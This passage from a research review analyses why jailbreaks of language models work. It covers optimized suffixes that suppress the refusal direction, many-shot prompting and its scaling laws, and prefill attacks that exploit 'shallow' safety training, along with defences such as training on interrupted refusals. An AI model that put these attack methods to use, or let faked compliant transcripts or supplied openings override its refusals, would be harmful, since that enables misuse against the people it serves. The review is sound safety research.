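As Arditi and colleagues found, an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction and a random one does not. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how closely this suppression is related to success. They produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They defined the push of a suffix as

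push = (a · v) − (a′ · v)

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the model's activation for the plain request, and a′ is its activation for the request with the suffix. A positive push means the suffix moved the model away from refusal.

A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on every model. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 13 on Qwen2.5 and by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2, the least affected model. In an analysis that combined several factors, push was the strongest factor on three of the four models. On Vicuna, how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction mattered more.

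The similarity in meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix found for one would work on the other. It explained between 0% and 4.8% of the variation, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Some suffixes failed on the request used to find them but worked on others.

This weak link rules out cues that are specific to a topic. If a suffix worked by making a request about weapons look like a request about chemistry homework, it should work best on other requests about weapons. But a cue about tone or format would work on any topic, so the result is compatible with both Zhao and colleagues' account and disruption. The strong effect of push doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Activity along the refusal direction is close to the model's decision, so any suffix that gets a model to comply will probably reduce it, however the suffix works.

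The refusal direction also varies more across kinds of refusal than it first seemed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including responses to harmful content, to questions that lacked necessary information, and to requests for something the model couldn't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for several pairs.

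Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly affected how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more details. Removing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests it should have declined for reasons other than safety.

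This suggests a way to distinguish the two accounts of suffixes. Researchers could add a suffix to a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. If the suffix crowds out the request in general, the model should also stop pointing out the missing information. If the suffix acts specifically on the model's judgement of harm, the model should still point it out.

A second test would check whether optimized suffixes suppress the model's harmfulness direction, which has been found to be separate from its refusal direction. In *HARC*, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Requests reworded by another model suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. *HARC* left out optimized suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them, but that analysis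 covered only the refusal direction. If a suffix left the harmfulness direction active, the model would have represented the request as harmful without refusing it, so a misleading cue about harm couldn't explain the jailbreak.

### Why some models resisted

Suffix search did not work on every model. Meade, Patel and Reddy ran GCG on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). Six of these, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had undergone preference training for safety. The developers of the other seven had used only fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful responses, using 25 requests and three searches for each model or group of models.

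Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on the six preference-trained models, but they worked on several of the fine-tuned models. Suffixes found on Llama-2 7B didn't work on Llama-2 13B, nor did those found on 13B work on 7B. When the researchers repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment with its original settings, they got similar results for the models that both studies covered. The two studies reached different conclusions about transfer mainly because the later one tested more preference-trained models.

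These failures of transfer seem to conflict with Angell and colleagues' results, since two models from one family are probably quite similar. But Angell and colleagues tested whether strength on one model predicts success on another across many kinds of jailbreak, while Meade and colleagues tested whether a particular searched string still works. A searched string may depend more on details of the source model than a role-play prompt does.

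Direct attacks showed a similar gap. After 100 steps of the search, suffixes raised the harmful response rate by at least 40 percentage points on a set of fine-tuned models, but did not raise it on Llama-2 7B or one of the Starling models. The final suffixes for Llama-2 13B raised it by an average of only 4 points.

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Llama-2 on ordinary conversations with answers written by the chat version. It refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, and more reliably than one of the Starling models. But a search for an adversarial suffix succeeded against it within the first few steps. Two models can therefore look alike on ordinary safety tests and differ greatly under attack, as Geirhos and colleagues' account of shortcuts would predict. The vulnerability explanation would predict the same result if the two models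 had learned the same rule and one was just easier to search.

Preference training might produce a deeper safety policy, or it might only make the search harder. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, before many searches on preference-trained models had converged. Two of the three suffixes for Llama-2 13B produced no harmful responses, so the average depended entirely on the third. Meade and colleagues don't claim that these models have no effective suffixes, and other studies found some. Zou and colleagues reported 84% success on Llama-2 7B, and Arditi and colleagues reported 28% to 36% for the three Llama-2 models with a suffix tailored to each request. The studies used different requests and judged responses differently, but they leave little doubt that the models were vulnerable.

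The table also compares several kinds of attack, using success rates (in percent) from Arditi and colleagues. They classify Llama-2 as preference-trained and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, as fine-tuned. For the last two columns, they edited each model's weights so that it could not represent the refusal direction. All columns but the last include each model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

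| Model | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | Rewording by another model | Suffix for each request | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |

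Llama-2 did much better than Qwen against hand-written jailbreaks and rewording. Neither attack uses gradients, so we wouldn't expect this difference if preference training only made gradient-guided search harder. This is some evidence that Llama-2's policy generalizes further, but a model that refuses too readily would produce the same pattern, and these tests include no harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

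The last two columns, however, show that without the system prompt, removing one direction disabled refusal in Llama-2 about as thoroughly as in Qwen. Both kinds of model therefore seem to rely on a similarly narrow mechanism for refusal, which is harder to affect through the prompt in Llama-2. Some of Llama-2's resistance may come from the explicit safety guidelines in its system prompt rather than from preference training, though Arditi and colleagues suspect that the prompt's content is not the whole explanation.

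Llama-2 and Qwen also differ in their data and in much else, as do the models in Meade and colleagues' main comparison. For example, several of the preference-trained models had been tested extensively by people trying to break them. Meade and colleagues removed most of these differences in one comparison, where they trained the same small model (1.3 billion weights) on the same safety data twice, once by fine-tuning and once by preference training. The two versions were equally easy to break. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference training to work properly, and they may be right. But their only controlled comparison does not support the idea that preference training by itself produces a deeper policy.

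## Many-shot prompting and learning from context

In many-shot prompting, the attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adds the request they want answered. The model tends to continue the pattern. Unlike an optimized suffix, which comes from a long search and usually looks like noise, a many-shot prompt normally involves no search, and a person can read all of it.

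The attack relies on an ability developers want models to have. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a language model will translate the next word, even though nobody asked it to and its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning and call the examples "shots". It works for arithmetic, summaries and tasks the user has just invented, and models usually do better with more examples. The number of examples is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. During 2023 the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which made room for hundreds of examples.

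### From five examples to 256

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used requests for help with misuse, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the fake assistant answered with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on misuse requests, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

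The examples didn't have to match the final request. Examples from every category of misuse except deception worked about as well on a request for help with deception as examples of deception did, but the attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination. The model was therefore doing more than copying answers it had just read, and what it learned depended on how varied the examples were.

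### A power law

The success rate is a poor measure when success is rare, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They found that

average of −log p(harmful answer) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets its starting level, the exponent α sets how quickly examples reduce it, and K is the level it can't fall below, however many examples there are. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with a slope of −α and an intercept that depends on C.

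As an invented example, suppose K is zero and the attacker needs a negative log-likelihood of 2, or a probability of about 14%.

| C | Exponent α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0 | No number is enough |

With an exponent of 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. Halving the exponent helps far more in this case, and an exponent of zero would stop the attack at any prompt length.

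Anil and colleagues fitted the law at several stages of ordinary safety training. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer to a prompt with no examples became less likely, but the exponent didn't fall. They then trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks with up to 30. Again the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed, whether the training used imitation or reinforcement learning.

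The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, including trivia, logic questions and common-sense reasoning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have higher exponents, so they learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before giving harmful answers. Anil and colleagues infer that the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defence that blocked the mechanism could also damage a model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

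The shared curve is only moderate evidence for this, because different mechanisms can produce power laws. The measure is also less reliable for long answers, since a model that picks up the style and format of the examples will assign a higher probability to a similar answer even if it has become no more willing to help. The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem and also follow a power law.

### Examples as evidence

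To continue a prompt well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is, and the examples help to settle this. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior probability for each task it might be performing and updates it after each example. With two possible tasks, the probability of the next example after n examples is

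p = [ρ₊ P₊^(sn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(sn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(sn) + ρ₋ P₋^(sn)]

For a jailbreak, the "plus" task is to answer harmful requests and the "minus" task is to behave as trained. Each ρ is a prior probability, and each P is the probability that a task gives to an example of compliance. The number s measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. The formula is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable each task has become. The odds of the two tasks are easier to follow:

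odds after n examples = (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(sn)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds that the assistant answers harmful requests are one in a million, and each example is 1.1 times as likely under that task as under the other. With s equal to 1, the odds become even when 1.1ⁿ reaches a million, which takes about 145 examples. If much stronger safety training squares the prior odds, to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 290 examples, only twice as many.

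| Examples | Probability of the harmful task, prior odds of one in a million | Probability of the harmful task, prior odds of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | under 0.001% |
| 145 | 50% | under 0.001% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| 290 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 350 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The change is so sudden that a developer who tested the first model with 100 examples would see almost no harmful answers, even though 200 examples would produce them nearly every time. Making each example less persuasive protects the model much better than lowering the prior. If the ratio were 1.01 instead of 1.1, the attacker would need about 1,390 examples, and if it were 1, examples would have no effect.

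Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the probability of the harmful task still rose almost to one. This matches Anil and colleagues' finding about the intercept. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning also mainly changed the prior. A form of preference training changed more of what the models had learned about each task, so safety training can change more than the prior.

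The fit doesn't show that language models reason this way. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theoretical basis. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian.

The simple version also counts every example equally, while real models seem to learn less from each additional one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by writing

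log odds = b + γ n^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is 0.5, squaring the prior odds doubles b and therefore quadruples the number of examples needed to reach even odds. The simple Bayesian version would only double it. The practical value of lowering the prior therefore depends a good deal on how quickly additional examples lose their force.

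Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from an assistant with a particular personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They also added a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from that personality. The effects of the two methods added up as the formula predicts, with the vector acting like a change in the prior. The formula's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and its predictions of the number of examples at which the model would switch had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number. The pattern was similar for a harmless task, learning swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

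This is stronger evidence than a well-fitting curve, because the researchers changed the supposed prior and the number of examples separately. But the formula describes averages over many prompts, on tasks with only two or three possible answers, so it might not hold when a model writes out a dangerous procedure.

### Training that lowered the exponent

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result from training. (Panickssery had also worked on the original study.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the real assistant refusing or answering politely, and the rest were ordinary conversations. Half of the attacks used the model's standard user and assistant labels in the fake conversation. The other half used invented labels, as an attacker might if the company running the model removed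 the standard ones from users' messages.

The table gives the share of responses that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled inappropriate under the longest attacks, which had 28 examples for one set of harmful requests and 48 for the others.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21% | 4% |
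| Insults | 96% | 0% |

The slope also became much flatter. For insults it went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped. Ackerman and Panickssery think the invented labels were responsible, because without them the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set.

The model could still learn from harmless examples. It did as well as before on a task where it had to infer from examples alone that it should label digits as odd or even. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The model kept its ability to learn from examples partly because the training set included a few number-sequence tasks for that purpose. Even so, the result shows that a developer can weaken the attack without destroying in-context learning, which Anil and colleagues had feared would be difficult.

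The protection may fail with longer prompts. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope after fine-tuning was still negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window they used, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 with 128,000 tokens.

### Results on newer models

Later models resist the basic attack better than Claude 2.0 did. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks with 256 examples succeeded on only 10.7% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% with DeepSeek-V3. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5%. Success still generally rose with the number of examples. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026)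 found the same trend in several models that accept pictures as well as text.

A low success rate for many-shot prompting is weak evidence that a model resists other attacks that use a long conversation. Many-shot prompting with 32 examples succeeded on 10.2% of requests to GPT-4o and 10.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack that escalated gradually over several turns succeeded on 46.0% and 57.0%, respectively. The many-shot format has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained these models against it in particular.

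Longer reasoning can be another defence for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems along with a marked passage that the models were supposed to ignore. The attacker filled the passage with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. The attack often worked when the models reasoned briefly, but its success rate usually fell towards zero as they reasoned for longer. Results were mixed for misuse requests, where it was sometimes unclear what the safety rules prohibited.

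Chen and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, as they added examples before the same harmful request. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts. They moved steadily closer to those for harmless prompts as examples were added, and lay among them by 16 examples. This gradual shift is what we would expect if evidence from the examples accumulates. It doesn't show that the model stopped recognizing the harm, because activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones may also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

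The results of their defence are harder to explain by simple accumulation. They added one fixed example of a harmful request being refused and varied its position. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Position of the refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

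Zhang and colleagues' formula subtracts the evidence of harmless examples from the evidence of harmful ones, so the order of the examples should make no difference. But order mattered greatly in these tests, where one refusal at the end outweighed dozens of compliant answers. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar. Refusals placed before a 205-shot attack reduced its success only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after it reduced success to 2%.

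A Bayesian account could allow for this if it assumed that an assistant's behaviour may change during a conversation, since recent behaviour would then be better evidence than earlier behaviour. The effect could also have a simpler cause, such as greater attention to the end of the prompt. The refusal doesn't seem to work by distracting the model from the user's request, because scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

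### Long prompts without harmful examples

If the examples work as evidence, replacing them with irrelevant text should stop the attack. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using Llama and Qwen models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating a single example also worked, as did meaningless filler text. As prompts grew longer, the success rate peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

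Most of these prompts also contained a malicious instruction, which complicates the comparison. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length. The instruction may therefore have caused much of the effect, with the long text only weakening the model's resistance to it. Harmless questions and answers aren't completely neutral either, since they show an assistant that always answers, while filler text shows nothing about the assistant.

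Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that surrounding a harmful request with harmless text raised compliance in several model families. So length itself affects compliance, probably because safety training includes too few very long prompts. That would be mismatched generalization, which can occur alongside learning from examples.

Kim and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning are closer to what the evidence account predicts. Harmful examples raised the attack success rate and harmless ones did not. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable to harmless ones. The tuning may have made it more likely to refuse after a long list of harmful answers without making it refuse reliably in long prompts.

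### A cue, an adversarial input or a reasonable inference

Many-shot prompting could work because it disturbs a surface cue, because it is an adversarial input, or because the model draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence about which assistant is speaking. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of adding examples | Relation to harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
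| Surface cue | Refusal fails once the cue is missing or outweighed, so there is no reason to expect a steady exponent | None in particular |
| Adversarial input | Success depends on the exact text, so there is no reason to expect a regular law | None in particular |
| Inference from misleading evidence | Success rises predictably, and the exponent stays the same if training only lowers the prior | The same kind of curve, and models that learn faster are easier to mislead |

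The evidence counts most clearly against the adversarial explanation in the narrow sense, where a search has altered the input. Anil and colleagues put the examples in random order, and the attack still worked when they changed the speaker labels, which moved the intercept but barely affected the slope. They also combined the examples with an optimized suffix. Without examples, the suffix greatly raised the chance of a harmful answer, but it had much less effect in long prompts, perhaps because it depended on its position. Many-shot prompts are adversarial only in the broader sense that somebody designed them to cause a failure, since an ordinary user is very unlikely to type out 256 answers to harmful requests by accident.

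A surface cue could explain why filler text works, if the model had learned to refuse mainly in short conversations. It doesn't explain why varied examples worked on a new topic when narrow ones failed, or why the scaling law resembles the one for trivia questions. Inference from the examples explains both. The model can infer that an assistant that has helped with fraud, violence and drugs will probably help with deception too, while one that has only written discriminatory text might not.

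An assistant that has answered 200 harmful requests will probably answer the next one, so the inference is sound as a prediction about the transcript. The model's mistake is to act on that prediction. The conversation is fake, and even a real record of bad behaviour would be no reason to continue the behaviour. The attack is also a case of competing objectives, because continuing the transcript conflicts with refusing. The persona questions fit this description especially well, and some researchers explain jailbreaks in general as a change of persona.

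But some of what the models did was not sound inference. Zaremba and colleagues' models were supposed to ignore the marked passage, so the wrong answers in it were no evidence about the sum. The models still often followed those answers when they reasoned only briefly. The examples seem to influence a model even when they are not evidence, though it can resist that influence if it has time to apply the rule.

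Ackerman and Panickssery's result fits the inference account if fine-tuning taught the model that answers in a user's message are poor evidence about how it should behave. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio for each fake answer would move towards 1, while examples of a harmless task would remain informative. The result would also fit if the model had learned a new shortcut, refusing whenever a prompt looks like a many-shot attack. Their tests provide some evidence against a crude version of this shortcut, because the model continued long harmless conversations without refusing. A better test would use long conversations in which the fake assistant answers harmful requests but the final request is harmless. The model would help with that request if it had learned to disregard the fake answers, and refuse if it was reacting to the format.

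## Answers begun on the model's behalf

A many-shot prompt puts fake answers in the user's message, whereas in a prefill attack the attacker writes the start of the model's real answer and lets the model continue. This opening is usually a short phrase of agreement, which the attacker can write without any search.

Prefill works because a language model chooses each token based on the prompt and the answer so far, without any record of who wrote the earlier tokens. Anyone running their own copy of an open model controls all of this text. Some companies have also let customers write the start of the model's answer, for instance to set its format, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2024.

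Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began its answers with the same short text every time. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that beginning a model's answer for it, known as prefilling, worked consistently on all the major open models they tested, although some reasoning models resisted generic openings.

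Prefill leaves the request unchanged, so it can't work by removing words that might cue a refusal. Researchers still often cite it as evidence that safety training is "shallow," which readers can easily take to mean that models refuse on surface cues.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers.

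Refusals are formulaic. Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tried such openings on the base version of the model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training could produce a model that passes standard safety tests just by making these openings likely.

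To find out whether it had, the researchers gave the base and safety-trained versions of a model the same harmful request and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. They then measured how much the two versions differed in predicting the next token:

divergence at position k = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summed over all possible tokens w

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token w, and q(w) is the probability that the base model gives it. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

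Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.54. If, later in the answer, the trained model gives two possible tokens 50% each and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence is only 0.005.

The trained Llama and Gemma models diverged from their base models much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, they continued it much as the base models would have.

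Training that lowers only the probability of a harmful answer's first token can make a model look safer than it is. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first factor to one in a million and leaves the second at 90%, the answer will almost never appear in testing. But an attacker who supplies the first token will get the rest 90% of the time.

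Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2 7B further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began harmfully but switched to a refusal within 100 tokens. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix, first set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
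| Optimized suffix, second set of requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling answers with varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The suffixes became less effective, as we would expect if they worked partly by making the model likely to begin by agreeing. They still succeeded fairly often, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than make such an opening likely.

The extra safety training might have helped even without the interrupted answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Llama-2 7B on the same safety data. After training on ordinary refusals, a 50-token prefill still succeeded on 80.4% of requests. After training on refusals that followed a harmful opening, it succeeded on 9.0%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the interrupted answers.

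The protection weakens when the harmful opening is longer than those used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave harmful openings of 500 tokens to a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this kind of training. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused.

A different experiment by Qi and colleagues also suggests that the first tokens of an answer are important. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions of the first five tokens, and a much weaker one for later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

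### Why training mostly changes the first tokens

Safety training mainly affects how refusals begin, even though its examples are whole refusals. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what the base model can already do.

When a model is trained to imitate refusals, most of the learning happens where the refusal starts. The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A base model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, so 1 − p is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way, the model might give a later token 95%, so 1 − p is only 0.05.

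Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for imitation and for a common form of preference training. If the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. A training step hardly changes the predictions there, so the next step has little to correct either.

Real models don't meet this assumption. In measurements of two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C and guarantees nothing. The measurements support only the weaker claim that later tokens usually provide less to learn from than early ones.

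Qi and colleagues suggest that another cause is a lack of practice in recovering from harmful openings. People rarely write examples in which an assistant begins to help with a crime and then refuses. A model that trains on its own answers instead stops producing harmful openings once it has learned to refuse. This is a gap in training coverage, as in mismatched generalization.

If models tend to continue what they have begun, inserting harmful text should also work later in an answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They then compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2 7B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each kind, with 50 harmful tokens in each attack.

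| Further training | Prefill | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful passage inserted elsewhere | 11.0 | 3.4 |

The model can stop refusing partway through a response as readily as it continues a harmful answer. The first tokens usually determine the outcome because nothing later contradicts them, but the model can still depart from them.

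### What the model registers about the request

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined the activations of small open models under a prefill attack. A probe for harm assigned a score between 0 and 1 to the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Refusals of plain requests | Refusals with prefill | Average harm score where the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
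| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

In the smallest Qwen model, harmful requests that the model refused averaged 0.966, and harmless requests averaged 0.055. Prefilling the answer also reduced refusals from 98% to 24% in a model with 7 billion weights, and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

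As Kwon points out, the attack could not have affected the model's recognition of harm as measured at the last prompt token. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the prefill comes after the prompt, so the activations at that token are identical with and without the attack. The scores there therefore can't show whether recognition survived the attack. They were, however, already high for requests the model went on to answer, so weak recognition of harm doesn't explain its compliance.

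Nearly every request succeeded under the full attack, which left little variation to study. Kwon therefore used a weaker opening that split 70 harmful requests into 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The harm signal seems to have had some influence when the opening was weaker, though the sample is small.

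### Restoring the signal early or late

Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding a harm-associated direction to the model's activations during the answer. In this test, the first half of the answer consisted of the supplied opening and about seven tokens the model generated.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Only where the answer begins | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
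| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole answer | 41% |

The first half was enough for the full effect. Adding the direction only to tokens the model had generated restored at most 3% of refusals, so the supplied opening was essential. In a related test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and a random direction of the same size restored 14% on average, so part of the effect comes from general disruption.

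A larger change to the activations worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations early in a normal refusal and early in a compliant answer. Adding this difference in the first half restored refusal to 74% on requests Kwon had not used to compute it. A random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%, so the change didn't make the model refuse everything.

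### An ordinary tendency to continue text

These results show when refusal fails, but two mechanisms could explain them. The opening might suppress something that safety training built, or the model might continue it like any other text. Kwon tested this by preventing the first few generated tokens from attending to the opening and, as a control, blocking the same amount of attention to the rest of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with harmful content.

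| Model | No blocking | Opening blocked | Rest of prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat version | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base version | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base version | 68 | 30 | 66 |

The base versions had no safety training for the opening to suppress, yet they depended on the opening in much the same way. Kwon concludes that prefill works mainly through models' ordinary tendency to continue a text.

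Safety training had more effect when the model could not attend to the opening. In the 1.5B chat model, blocking attention to the opening raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% under the control. The chat model also shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did. But the 7B chat model did not clearly show the same rise in refusals, and nobody has run these experiments on the largest models.

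### Recognizing harm too late

Some attacks on the prompt show a similar delay. In *HARC*, role-play and reworded prompts suppressed the harmfulness or refusal direction only at first. During the answer, both directions became strongly active, as they would in an ordinary harmful answer, but the model kept answering.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to use the late signal. They interrupted a harmful answer with the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Without the markers, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Inserting them raised the refusal rate to more than 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues had found that optimized suffixes act through the same markers, so it seems that whether a model refuses or answers is normally determined at the start of its turn.

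In open models, a probe at the inserted markers separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. But by then the harmful conversations already included part of a harmful answer. The probe may have been detecting that answer, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the model had distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

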